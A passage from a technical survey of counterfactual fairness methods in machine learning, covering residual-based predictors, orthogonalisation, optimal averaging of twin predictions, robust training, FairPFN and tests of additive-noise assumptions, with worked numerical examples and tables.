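Adding the parents' race to the sensitive variables does not solve the problem. Fawkes and colleagues observe that the parents' race is associated with the same features one generation back. For example, a mother's race is associated with the wealth and schooling of the home she was born into, which partly affect her daughter's test scores but are not caused by anyone's race in the model. Adding the grandparents' race moves the problem back another generation, and Fawkes and colleagues doubt that independent noise would become believable at any generation. They also note that correcting for more of a family's history brings the modeller closer to the constructivist view, since it becomes hard to separate race from that history.

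### Keeping the equations and changing the background

An intervention holds a person's noise fixed and breaks an equation. A backtracking counterfactual does the reverse: it keeps every equation and supposes that the background conditions were different. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give the first general formal account. They illustrate it with the same three equations that De Lara and colleagues use:

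$$V_1 = U_1, \qquad V_2 = V_1 + U_2, \qquad V_3 = V_1 + V_2 + U_3$$

Somebody has $V_1 = 1$, $V_2 = 2$ and $V_3 = 2$, so the noise terms are 1, 1 and −1. What if $V_2$ had been 3? An intervention sets $V_2$ to 3 and leaves the noise alone, which gives $V_3 = 1 + 3 - 1 = 3$. With backtracking, something earlier has to explain the change:

| What explains the higher $V_2$ | $V_1$ | $U_2$ | $V_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
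| $U_2$ alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $V_1$ alone | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

There are infinitely many other explanations, so additive noise no longer guarantees a single answer. The modeller has to add a distribution, $P_B(U^* \mid U)$, that specifies how likely each alternative background $U^*$ is, given the actual background $U$.

Twins therefore now share the same noise only if the modeller chooses a distribution that keeps it fixed. The law school applicant has a true noise of 0.5. If only her race changes, her white twin scores 38.0, as under an intervention. But in a history where she was white, her family might also have had more wealth. If her noise rises by the average gap of 3.1, the twin has a noise of 3.6 and scores 41.1. The predictor that uses the fitted residual was unfair in the earlier analysis, but it gives the applicant and this twin the same prediction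 because both have a residual of 3.6. A predictor that uses the true noise now gives them different predictions.

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid the choice by keeping race fixed. They ask what would have had to be different for this person, with their actual race, to get another outcome, rather than what would have happened to a person of another race. Because they don't intervene on any variable, they don't need to assume modularity.

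In an example from Bynum and colleagues, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but only those minority applicants whose qualifications are above zero. Qualifications follow a standard normal distribution in both groups. Bynum and colleagues hold each person's group fixed, draw new qualifications, and keep the draws that lead to a job offer. The qualifications kept for a majority applicant cover the whole range and average 0, while those kept for a minority applicant are all above zero and average about 0.8. They call this a difference in opportunity, and one of their criteria requires such distributions to be the same for every group. They also measure effort, the distance between a person's actual qualifications and those that would have brought an offer. A minority applicant at −1 has to gain at least one point, while a majority applicant has to gain nothing.

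This detects the employer's double standard without constructing a white or Black version of anybody. It does not settle whether the qualifications are themselves a product of unequal schooling, which Bynum and colleagues ask in a footnote. It also still requires an independence assumption. In the simplest version, the modeller redraws the noise of whatever a person can change from its distribution in the whole population and holds everything else fixed. Bynum and colleagues note that the redrawn noise must be independent of the other noise. If family wealth differs between the groups and affects how easily people can gain qualifications, the redrawn cases will make some opportunities look more equal than they are.

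## Building predictors from the part of the data that the sensitive variable does not affect

Given a causal model and its intervention on A, a counterfactually fair predictor can use anything that A does not affect. In an additive noise model, this includes the noise of every feature. Some methods estimate the noise by regression. Others remove the correlation between the features and A, average over a person's counterfactual twins, or train on the twin for which the predictor performs worst.

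Comparing the fairness of these methods is hard because no dataset contains people's counterfactual twins. Some researchers write a simulator, which can produce the true twin of each person it generates. Others fit a causal model to real data and score their predictors on the twins that the model implies. If the predictor was built with that same model, the score mainly measures whether the predictor agrees with the model. Such a test would find no unfairness in the example where race causes only 5 of the 8.1 LSAT points.

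### Subtracting the fitted values

The oldest method is the Level 3 predictor, which regresses college grades and LSAT scores on race and sex and predicts first-year grades from the two residuals. Kusner and colleagues fitted this predictor and three others to 80% of the law students and tested them on the rest. The error is the square root of the average squared error, on the scale of the standardised first-year grade:

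| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | college grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | college grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | the two residuals | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The Level 3 predictor's error is about 5% higher than the full predictor's. The Level 2 predictor does worse still, probably because it has to treat some of the information the scores contain about a student as random noise. The differences are small, and the table has no margins of error.

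This 2017 experiment measured how much accuracy is lost by making predictors fair, but it did not test whether the fair predictors were fair. Its only fairness test covered the full and unaware predictors, using students simulated from the paper's own fitted Level 2 model. The other two predictors are fair if their causal models are right, but nobody tested them against a different model.

### Removing the correlation

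Regression on A is simple when A has a few values, but harder when A is continuous, like age, or consists of several variables, like the income, occupation and neighbourhood that make up social position. For such cases, *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias* (Chen and Zhu, 2024) proposes changing the features as little as possible while making them uncorrelated with A. Any predictor can then use the altered features.

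Arrange the features in a matrix X with one row per person and one column per feature, and let $a$ be the column of sensitive values. Subtract the average from every column. The task is to solve

$$\min_{Z,W}\ \lVert X - ZW^\top\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top ZW^\top = 0,\quad W^\top W = I$$

The norm is the Frobenius norm, so the objective is the sum of the squared changes to the entries of X. The first constraint makes every altered feature uncorrelated with A. Each of the k columns of W is a set of weights for combining the features, and Z contains each person's scores on the k combinations. A small k compresses the data, which is why this is called a low-rank problem.

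The solution has a closed form. The columns $w_j$ of W are the first k right singular vectors of X, which are the directions in which the features vary most. The scores are

$$z_{ij} = x_i^\top w_j - \lambda_j a_i, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\langle Xw_j, a\rangle}{\langle a, a\rangle}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the slope from a linear regression of the j-th score on A, so the method subtracts fitted values from scores, much as Level 3 subtracts them from features. If k equals the number of features, nothing is compressed and the altered data are

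$$X - \frac{a a^\top X}{a^\top a}$$

The altered features are the residuals from a linear regression of each feature on the sensitive variable A. For instance, suppose two people in one group have scores of 7 and 5, and two in the other have 3 and 1. The group averages are 6 and 2. Subtracting each person's group average from their score gives altered scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1.

Chen and Zhu also prove a theorem to justify the method. They assume that A and the features have independent noise and are jointly normal, and conclude that a predictor based on the features is counterfactually fair if the features are uncorrelated with A. They first use the standard result that uncorrelated, jointly normal variables are independent because their joint density is the product of their separate densities. They then infer from this independence that changing A would not change the features.

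That second step is not valid in general. Let A and U be independent standard normal variables, and let X equal U when A is positive and −U when A is negative. X is standard normal for every value of A, so A and X are jointly normal and uncorrelated, as the theorem requires. But someone with A = 1 and X = 1 has a counterfactual twin with A = −1 and X = −1, and a predictor that uses X treats them differently. The step is valid when the noise is additive. If $X = \beta A + U$, with U independent of A, the regression recovers β and the altered feature is U. An appendix to the paper uses linear equations of this kind to show when joint normality holds.

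Without normality, the first step fails too, because variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose that income, in thousands, is

$$X = 60 - 2A^2 + U$$

where A is age in decades above or below 45, and ages are distributed symmetrically around 45. Income rises until 45 and then falls, so its correlation with age is zero and the method leaves it unchanged. Yet a 45-year-old who earns 60 has a 65-year-old twin who earns 52. The problem does not arise when A has two values, because a straight line can pass through both group averages. It arises with continuous variables such as age, for which the method was designed.

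Chen and Zhu tested the method on two real datasets, COMPAS and Adult, using binary sensitive variables. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and researchers use it to predict who will reoffend within two years. Adult contains census records, which they use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The unfairness score is the average change in the predicted probability from switching a person to the other group.

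| Data and sensitive variable | Predictor | Accuracy | AUC | Unfairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, race | Ordinary | 57.4% | 0.721 | 0.227 |
| COMPAS, race | Orthogonalised | 56.7% | 0.676 | 0.006 |
| Adult, sex | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.813 | 0.278 |
| Adult, sex | Orthogonalised (sparse version) | 76.6% | 0.781 | 0.053 |

AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case, such as a reoffender, above a random negative one. AUC falls on both datasets, even though accuracy on Adult rises slightly, so the altered features lose information. The twins for the score came from a mapping between groups that was estimated from the data, not from a simulator. On COMPAS, which has five features besides race, accuracy was highest at k = 5, where the method is the same as linear residual regression.

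The results for continuous variables are weaker. One task was to predict violent crime in a community from data that included an ethnic group's share of the population. Orthogonalisation reduced the unfairness score from 0.235 to 0.105, while a competing method based on adversarial training brought it below 0.01 with a similar prediction error. On simulated car insurance data, which are linear and normal, the theory predicts a score close to zero, but the actual score was 0.131, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary predictor.

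Chen and Zhu wrote the equations for the insurance data themselves, so they could have computed the true twins. Instead, they scored the predictors on twins from a fitted neural model. The high score could therefore come from an unfair predictor or from errors in the twins.

### Combining a person with their twins

The methods so far remove the influence of A from each feature. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, keep the features but combine them with those of the person's twins:

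1. Infer the person's noise from their features and group.
2. Compute their twin for every other value of A.
3. Combine the features of the person and the twins with a symmetric function, meaning one whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs, such as an average.
4. Train any predictor on the combined features and the noise.

In the earlier equation $X = 2A + U$, a woman with A = 1 and X = 5 has noise U = 3, so her twin with A = 0 has X = 3. The average of their X values is 4 and the noise is 3 whichever of them applies, so any predictor that uses only the average and the noise is fair.

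With additive noise and known equations, combining a person's features under the different values of A adds no information to the noise, although Zuo and colleagues present it as a way to use information that is lost by relying on the noise alone. The average in the example is always U + 1. More generally, if a person's noise determines their features under every value of A, it also determines any combination of those features. The combination can still help a simple predictor such as a linear regression, which can't form curved functions of the noise on its own but can use any that the averaged features contain. It can also help if the noise estimates are poor, because the features then contain information that the estimates miss.

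The experiments were of this last kind, with neural networks that estimated the noise and generated the twins. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive variable, one of the two networks gave these results, averaged over five runs:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Average change for a twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 0.229 |
| Trained with a penalty on differences between twins | 79.1% | 0.082 |
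| Combined features and noise | 79.3% | 0.016 |
| Variables that A does not affect, including noise | 78.6% | assumed to be zero |

The combined predictor's score is not zero, although the paper's theorem guarantees perfect fairness. The shortfall is larger on the law school data. With one network, the score fell from 0.135 for an ordinary predictor to 0.066. With the other, it fell only from 0.134 to 0.108, and the penalty method did slightly better. The score probably stays above zero because a network reproduces people only approximately. If we generate a person's twin and then the twin's own twin, we don't get back exactly the original person, so the combined predictions for the person and the twin differ.

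All these scores use counterfactual twins generated by the network used to build the predictor. This makes the test lenient, and true twins could reveal more unfairness.

The method also works for path-specific standards. It keeps features on the acceptable paths at their actual values and generates twins for the rest. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, Zuo and colleagues treated the effect of sex through education as acceptable, and their predictor's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

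### The most accurate fair prediction

Many predictors are counterfactually fair, including one that gives everyone the same score. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) identify the most accurate one in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, assuming that the sensitive variable A is independent of the features' noise U and that the model is invertible.

Let $m_a(u)$ be the average outcome among people in group a with noise u. This is the best prediction for such a person if fairness is no concern. A fair predictor has to give a person and their twins one common value, $c(u)$. For people with noise u, its expected squared error is

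$$\sum_a P(a)\, E\big[(Y - c)^2 \mid A=a, U=u\big]$$

The weights are the groups' shares of the population, P(a), because independence means that the groups have the same shares at every level of noise. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

$$c(u) = \sum_a P(a)\, m_a(u)$$

The best fair prediction averages the unrestricted predictions for a person and their twins, weighting each by its group's share. Zhou and colleagues prove the same result for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities.

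For example, let the groups be equally large and let

$$X = 2A + U, \qquad Y = X + A + \text{noise}$$

where the noise in Y averages zero. The woman with A = 1 and X = 5 has an unrestricted prediction of 5 + 1 = 6. Her twin has A = 0 and X = 3, so the twin's prediction is 3. The fair prediction for both is 4.5.

The same derivation gives the cost in accuracy. With two groups, let p be the share with A = 1 and let $D(u) = m_1(u) - m_0(u)$ be the gap between the two unrestricted predictions. Fairness moves the prediction by $(1-p)D$ in the group with A = 1 and by $pD$ in the other. The squared error therefore increases by

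$$p(1-p)^2D^2 + (1-p)p^2D^2 = p(1-p)D^2$$

averaged over everyone's noise. In the example D is always 3, so the added error is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. No counterfactually fair predictor can do better under these assumptions. For classifiers, the cost is the information that A would still provide about the outcome if we already knew the noise.

In the car insurance example, race does not affect accidents, so D is zero and fairness adds no prediction error. It adds a lot of error when A strongly affects the outcome. Whether that error counts as a loss depends on the outcome. Kusner and colleagues point out that Y may reflect past discrimination, and if so, part of the added error comes from not reproducing that discrimination.

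Fairness can also change one group's predictions more than the other's. Suppose only 10% of people have A = 1. The fair prediction for the woman and her twin is then 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3. The mean squared difference between the fair and unrestricted predictions drops to 0.81, but predictions in the small group are now 2.7 below the unrestricted ones, while those in the large group are only 0.3 above. If a higher score leads to a loan or a university place, fairness in this example hurts the minority. This can't happen to a group whose outcomes A lowers, since its predictions go up.

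### What averaging requires

The averaging formula weights groups by their overall shares, which gives the most accurate fair prediction only if U and A are independent. Suppose that 80% of the people with U = 3 have A = 1, although the groups are equally large overall. The most accurate fair prediction at U = 3 is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4. Averaging by overall group shares still gives 4.5, which is fair but less accurate. A more serious problem is that, without independence, a regression may not recover the right twins.

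Residual regression can reach the same optimum as averaging. In the example, Y equals 3A + U plus noise, and a regression of Y on U alone gives U + 1.5, which is 4.5 for both the woman and her twin. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found that averaging had lower error than noise-only predictors and the method of Zuo and colleagues on four simulated tasks. All three methods were given the true noise and twins, and all three were perfectly fair.

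The advantage of averaging must come from estimation, since the noise contains all the information a fair predictor can use. In a regression on U alone, two people with U = 3 can have outcomes 3 points apart because they belong to different groups. This variation makes the relationship harder to learn from limited data. Averaging avoids this problem by first fitting an unrestricted predictor that takes A as an input. One can also apply averaging to an existing predictor without retraining.

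In practice one has to estimate the twins. Zhou and colleagues prove limits on the resulting damage. Suppose that every estimated twin is within a distance ε of the true one, and that the unrestricted prediction changes by at most L when X changes by one unit. Then the predictions for people and their true twins differ by at most Lε on average. The squared error exceeds that of the best fair predictor by at most

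$$p(1-p)\big(L^2\varepsilon^2 + 2L\varepsilon\,E|D(U)|\big)$$

In the example, L = 1. Suppose the fitted equation is X = 3A + U instead of X = 2A + U, so that every twin is wrong by 1. The woman with X = 5 gets an estimated twin at X = 2, and her prediction is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. If her true twin, with X = 3, applied, the fitted equation would put that twin's counterpart at X = 6, and the prediction would be (3 + 7)/2 = 5. The two predictions differ by 1, and the added squared error is 4 instead of 2.25. The difference of 1 and the added error of 4 are both the largest the limits allow.

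Suppose the fitted equation is X = A + U. The woman's prediction is (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and her true twin's is (3 + 5)/2 = 4, so the unfairness is again 1. But the added squared error is only 1, less than half that of the best fair predictor. A modeller who chose the causal model with the most accurate final predictions would pick the wrong one. The limits also don't help much in checking a real predictor, because nobody knows ε outside a simulation.

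Zhou and colleagues examined such errors by adding random noise to the true twins and the true U. All the methods became less fair and usually less accurate, but averaging remained the best at every noise level. This was partly because estimated twins can look unlike anyone in the training data, and the predictor is unreliable for such twins. To address this, Zhou and colleagues add each estimated twin to the training data, labelled with the real person's outcome.

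They tested this remedy on law school data with gender as the sensitive variable. They fitted a generative model to the real students and used it to simulate new ones. The prediction methods had to estimate the twins, and the simulator's true twins were used only to score the results. Averaging with the extra training data had lower error and less unfairness than both the noise-only predictor and the combined features. This is better evidence than a score based on the twins a method estimates itself, but it doesn't show whether the simulator's equations describe real law students.

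### Training on the worst case

Ehyaei and colleagues use the noise to decide which people the predictor should treat alike, rather than to build the predictor itself. They use distributionally robust training, which minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within some distance δ of the training data, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data alone. These distributions come from moving people in the training data, and the distance depends on how far they move. Ehyaei and colleagues measure each move in the semi-latent space, where a person and their twin differ only in A. They ignore differences in A, so replacing a person with their twin adds nothing to the distance.

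Searching for the worst distribution at every training step would be slow. For linear causal models and linear predictors, the 2025 paper provides a formula instead. Let θ be the predictor's coefficients, and let M be the matrix that turns semi-latent coordinates into features. Then $M^\top\theta$ contains the weight of each semi-latent coordinate in the prediction. For losses that grow at a rate of at most $L_h$ and approach that rate for large errors, the worst-case loss is

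$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{a}\,\ell(\ddot v_{i,a}, y_i) \;+\; \delta L_h\,\lVert (M^\top\theta)_X\rVert_*$$

where $\ddot v_{i,a}$ is person i's twin in group a, $y_i$ is the person's actual outcome, and the maximum includes the actual person. The subscript X selects the weights on the noise of the non-sensitive features.

The first term assigns each person the highest loss among their twins. Suppose the woman with X = 5 has an outcome of exactly 6. The unrestricted predictor gives her 6 and her twin 3, so under absolute error her assigned loss is 3. A predictor that gives both of them 4.5 reduces it to 1.5. The worst-case loss is therefore lower for the fair predictor, even though it is less accurate for the woman herself.

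The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Here it limits how much the prediction can change when a person's noise changes a little. The penalty uses the dual of the norm that measures distance. For example, if distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

A linear predictor $\alpha A + \beta X$ in the same example equals

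$$(\alpha + 2\beta)A + \beta U$$

The regulariser penalises only β. If A could take unlimited values, the theorem would also require α + 2β = 0, which leaves the perfectly fair predictor β(X − 2A) = βU. With two groups, the theorem does not require this, and the first term only pushes the weight on A towards zero.

Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that when the equations are estimated, the method's excess worst-case loss shrinks as the sample grows. They assume that the estimated distances converge to the true ones, but a hidden common cause of A and the features can prevent this, however large the sample.

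They compared their method with ordinary training on Adult and COMPAS across 100 random seeds, with sex as the sensitive variable. The unfair area is the share of people for whom somebody within a distance of 0.05 would receive a different decision. The last column counts only the person's exact twins.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Unfair area | Different decision for a twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
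| Adult | Ordinary | 79% | 5% | 2% |
| Adult | Worst-case | 73% | 4% | 0% |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 68% | 26% | 22% |
| COMPAS | Worst-case | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Simulated | Ordinary | 69% | 40% | 38% |
| Simulated | Worst-case | 66% | 4% | 3% |

On COMPAS, unfairness falls by a large amount while accuracy drops two percentage points. The tradeoff looks poor on Adult, where accuracy falls by six points to remove unfairness that affected one person in fifty. Two other methods use adversarial training without a causal model. On COMPAS, one reduced the share of people whose twins receive a different decision to 16%, and the other raised it to 30%.

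The twins for Adult and COMPAS came from linear models fitted to the data, and the worst-case training used the same models. Only the simulated data had true twins. Their equations are

$$X_1 = 2A + U_1, \qquad X_2 = A - X_1 + U_2$$

and a positive outcome becomes more likely as $X_1 + X_2$ increases. This sum equals $A + U_2$. The most accurate classifier predicts a positive outcome when the sum is above zero, so it changes its decision for a twin when $U_2$ lies between −1 and 0. That is true of 34% of people, close to the 38% in the table.

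The low unfairness on Adult depends heavily on the causal model. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that sex affects education and working hours but not marital status, so a married man's female twin is also married. Zuo and colleagues assume that sex affects marital status, occupation and relationship. In their experiments, an ordinary predictor's probability differed by 0.23 on average between a person and their twin. The two studies use different features and scores, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but measured unfairness will usually be lower under a causal model in which sex affects fewer features.

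### Learning from simulated causal models

All of these methods require the user to supply a causal model. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to do without one. FairPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, that works on tables of data. They trained it on about 1.5 million simulated causal models, which took roughly three days on a single graphics card.

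Each training example starts with a random causal model in which a binary A has no causes. The simulator produces a table of people's features and outcomes, then removes every arrow leaving A and recomputes the outcomes with the same noise. The network takes the original table as input and learns to predict the recomputed outcomes. To apply it to real data, the user supplies the table and indicates which column is A, with no further training.

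This target differs slightly from the best fair prediction. In the example with X = 2A + U and Y = X + A, cutting the arrows out of A leaves an outcome of U, which is 3 for the woman and her twin. The averaging formula gives 4.5. Both are counterfactually fair, but only 4.5 minimises the error on actual outcomes.

Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 simulated datasets with known counterfactuals, measuring prediction error and the average effect of A on the predictions. In 40% of the datasets, no competing method was better on one measure without being worse on the other, even though FairPFN used only the observed data and some competitors had access to the true noise or the true twins. However, the average effect can be zero while A helps some people and harms others. FairPFN was also less consistent on datasets with fewer than 250 people.

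On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of A on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. The predictions for an individual and their counterfactual twin differed by less than 0.05 on the law school data and by less than 0.2 on Adult. Robertson and colleagues generated the twins from causal models they inferred from the data. FairPFN did not use those models, so the test is less circular than scoring a method on twins from the causal model it used, but it still depends on whether the inferred models are right. FairPFN removes the effect of only one variable at a time. When race was the sensitive variable in the law school data, its predictions became more strongly associated with sex.

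One of the competing methods took a simple average of the predictions for a person and their twin. It had a lower error than a predictor based on the true noise, and Robertson and colleagues recommend studying it further. Zhou and colleagues had proved the year before that this average, weighted by group size, is the most accurate fair prediction. FairPFN's predictions were close to the simple average, with a mean difference of 0.00 on the simulated data and 0.02 on the real data.

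FairPFN does not need a causal graph from the user, but it is trained only on simulated models in which A has no causes and is independent of the noise. When Robertson and colleagues tested it on data that violate this assumption, it behaved like an ordinary classifier.

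## When the noise is not additive

Most of these predictors subtract a fitted value from each feature and use the residual. Subtraction gives the correct counterfactual only if changing A shifts the feature by the same amount for everyone in a group. This assumption often fails, and only some of the failures can be detected in observational data.

### Unequal spread

Let the noise U be standard normal and independent of A, and suppose that A changes both the average of a feature and how much people vary around it:

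$$X = 2A + sU, \qquad s = 1 \text{ if } A = 0, \quad s = 2 \text{ if } A = 1$$

A person with a = 1 and x = 5 has noise (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5, so her twin with a = 0 has x = 1.5. A modeller who assumes additive noise would regress X on A and find group averages of 2 for a = 1 and 0 for a = 0. The modeller would then calculate her residual as 5 − 2 = 3 and give her twin x = 0 + 3 = 3.

A predictor based on residuals therefore gives her 3 points and her true twin only 1.5. For people below the average, the true twin gets the higher score instead. Someone with a = 1 and x = −1 has a residual of −3, and her true twin has −1.5. If a school admits everyone with a residual above 2, it takes 16% of the group with A = 1 and 2% of the other group, so the predictor also violates demographic parity.

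The residuals have a standard deviation of 2 in one group and 1 in the other, so additive noise and independence cannot both hold. The modeller has to decide which assumption to give up, because the data fit either choice. The same data would arise if the noise were additive but had twice the standard deviation in one group for reasons unrelated to the effect of A, and then 3 would be the right answer.

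### Scores with a ceiling

The law school twins with college averages above 4.0 are another visible failure. De Lara and colleagues attribute them to the linear model, and add that some twins do not fit the distribution of their supposed group. With the averages in Wightman's study, the additive model adds 0.36 to a Black student's grades, so every Black student above 3.64 gets a twin above 4.0. It also adds 8.1 points to LSAT scores, so every Black student above 39.9 gets a twin above the top score of 48. No statistical test is needed to reject the model here, because if grades in both groups run from 0 to 4 and the averages differ, adding a constant cannot turn one distribution into the other.

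A change of scale can help. In a post-nonlinear model, an increasing function g acts on the sum of effect and noise:

$$X = g\big(f(A) + U\big)$$

For grades, one could take $g(z) = 4/(1+e^{-z})$, which always lies between 0 and 4. Suppose that being white adds 0.5 to $z$. A Black student with an average of 3.0 then has a white twin at 3.33, close to the 3.36 of the additive model. For a Black student at 3.8, the white twin is at 4.16 under the additive model and at 3.88 under this one.

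Whether noise is additive thus depends on the units. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, point out that a training programme that raises everybody's earnings by the same amount does not raise everybody's log earnings by the same amount, and that test scores may have no natural scale at all. They also prove a theorem due to G.E.H. Reuter. If, for every value, a smaller share of one group than of the other scores below it, some increasing transformation of the scores makes the two groups' distributions differ only by a constant shift.

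The theorem does not help with the unequal-spread example, because its curves cross at x = −2. The group with A = 1 has more people at both the very top and the very bottom, and no increasing change of scale can turn this difference into a shift.

### Yes-or-no features

Many features in the Adult data, such as marital status and occupation, are categorical. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women have a job, and code having a job as 1 and not having one as 0. Regressing this variable on sex gives fitted values of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. A jobless woman has a residual of −0.4, and adding it to the men's fitted value gives her male twin a value of 0.2. An employed woman's twin gets 1.2 in the same way, but the only possible values are 0 and 1.

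The residuals can also undo the protection they are supposed to give. They are −0.4 or 0.6 for women and −0.6 or 0.4 for men. They average zero in both groups, but each value occurs in only one group, so it determines a person's sex and employment exactly. A decision tree trained on the residuals can therefore be as unfair as a predictor that receives both variables directly.

A more suitable model uses the noise to select the category. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that a woman has a job if U is above 0.6 and a man if U is above 0.4. An employed woman's male twin then certainly has a job. A jobless woman's U could be anywhere up to 0.6, so her twin has a job with probability one in three. The twins in this model are all possible people, but a jobless woman no longer has a single twin.

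### Testing for additivity

The basic check is to compare the residuals across groups and plot them against every other cause, such as college grades in the equation for the LSAT. If the noise is additive and independent, only the averages of X should differ between groups. Ding and colleagues describe three tests for such a constant shift, which earlier statisticians had proposed. Their setting is randomised experiments, where the question is whether a treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount.

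| Comparison between groups | Result under unequal spread | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of the variances | 4 instead of 1 | Misses differences in shape, and the standard F test is unreliable if the data are not normal |
| Largest vertical distance between the two curves after one is shifted by the difference in averages | 16 percentage points instead of 0 | The usual p-values are invalid |
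| Gap between the groups at each percentile | 0.7 at the 10th, 2 at the median, 3.3 at the 90th | The usual p-values are invalid |

The p-values fail because the modeller has to estimate the shift from the same data. To correct this, Ding and colleagues run a randomisation test for every plausible size of the shift and keep the largest p-value, plus a small allowance. They applied this method to an experiment on Head Start, the US federal preschool programme, and found that the programme's effect varied substantially between children, even after allowing for age, earlier skills and whether a child was learning two languages. A constant shift therefore failed in an educational setting where assignment was random, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming one for race and the LSAT.

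The newest test, in Lu and Song's *Tuning-Free Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity via Expectile Processes* (2026), replaces percentiles with expectiles. An expectile is like a mean, except that errors above and below it may carry different weights. Changing the weights moves the expectile from the bottom of the distribution to the top. Two groups differ by a constant shift exactly when the gap between their expectiles is the same for all weights. The shift then equals the gap at equal weights, which is the difference in means. Lu and Song use a resampling method to account for the error in estimating this shift. The test does not require choosing smoothing settings, but the outcome must have finite variance.

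Ding and colleagues rely on random assignment, which a school testing its LSAT equation could not do. Lu and Song's comparison of distributions would be easier to apply because their theory treats the two groups as independent samples. Testing grades and LSAT scores separately would still miss a difference between the groups in how the two residuals are related.

With a sample as large as 20,000 students, a test may also reject additivity because of a difference too small to affect anyone's prediction. Ding and colleagues similarly say that all effects vary in practice and that the question is whether they vary enough to matter. A school would therefore check how much its predictions would change under a different noise model.

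### A failure that no data can reveal

The rival LSAT equation, in which the noise changes sign between groups, would pass all of these tests. With U symmetric around zero and independent of A, the same kind of reversal is

$$X = 2A + (1-2A)U$$

The residuals are U in one group and −U in the other. Because U and −U have the same distribution, the reversal cannot be detected from the residuals, however large the sample.

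A person with a = 1 and x = 5 has U = −3, so her true twin has x = −3. The additive model puts the twin at x = 3 instead. A predictor proportional to the residual therefore gives her and her true twin opposite scores.

In both this example and the one with unequal spread, a factor s that depends on A multiplies the noise. Here s is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. Data determine the size of s but not its sign. A modeller who assumes additive noise also fixes the sign, and so assumes that people keep their rank. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) proves that assuming fully reversed ranks also determines what each individual's outcome would have been.

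Ding and colleagues find it difficult to imagine a practical case in which an effect varies substantially between people and still leaves the two curves parallel. A complete reversal of ranks is indeed hard to believe, but a milder example is not. Suppose that a test score consists of ability K, which a person would have whatever her race, and of luck with teachers and classmates. A white twin would have had other teachers and classmates, so her luck would have been different too:

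$$X_a = 2a + K + E_a$$

Here $X_a$ is the score a person would have with A = a, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ are independent. If K and both luck terms are normal with the same variance, the curves are parallel and the tests pass. But the correlation between a person's residual and her twin's is only 0.5, so for someone with a residual of 3, the twin's residual varies around 1.5. The additive model assigns the twin the full residual of 3, including the part due to luck, so it overstates how exceptional the twin of an exceptional student would be.

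### Matching ranks

If a modeller is willing to assume that people keep their rank, there is no need to assume additivity as well. In *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, the counterfactual value is the one at the same percentile of the other group. Let $F_a(x)$ be the share of group a at or below x. The twin is

$$x' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big)$$

In the unequal-spread example, 5 is at the 93rd percentile of the group with A = 1. The 93rd percentile of the other group is 1.5, which is the right answer. The paper assumes that people keep their rank among those with the same values of other background variables, not in the population as a whole. If the features affect one another, one can match them in causal order, starting with grades. The twin's LSAT score is then at the applicant's own percentile, but among members of the other group who have the twin's grades.

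A location-scale model is less flexible and needs less data. It assumes that A can change only the average and the spread:

$$X = f(A) + s(A)U, \qquad x' = f(a') + \frac{s(a')}{s(a)}\big(x - f(a)\big)$$

with s positive. In the example, this also gives 0 + (1/2) × 3 = 1.5.

The agreement is no coincidence. Suppose that X increases with U in every group and that U is continuous and independent of A. A person's rank in her group then equals the rank of her noise in the whole population:

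$$F_a(x) = P(U \le u) = F_{a'}(x')$$

All models of this kind that fit the data therefore give the same twin. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) illustrates this with invertible models. Two of them infer different noise for the same observation and still agree on the counterfactual, while another, which does not preserve ranks, gives a different answer. For the person at 5 under unequal spread, the options are:

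| Assumption | Fits the data? | Twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive, noise independent of A | No | 3 |
| Additive, noise varies more when A = 1 | Yes | 3 |
| Additive after an increasing change of scale | No | none |
| Location-scale, s positive | Yes | 1.5 |
| Same percentile | Yes | 1.5 |
| Ranks reversed | Yes | −1.5 |

Percentile matching needs large groups, especially near the top and bottom, where a few students determine the percentiles. Its basic version also works only for continuous features. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* describes a weaker version for discrete features, based on Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of people in the same order. Ties are still a problem. All jobless women share one rank, so keeping the order does not determine which third of them would have had a job as men.

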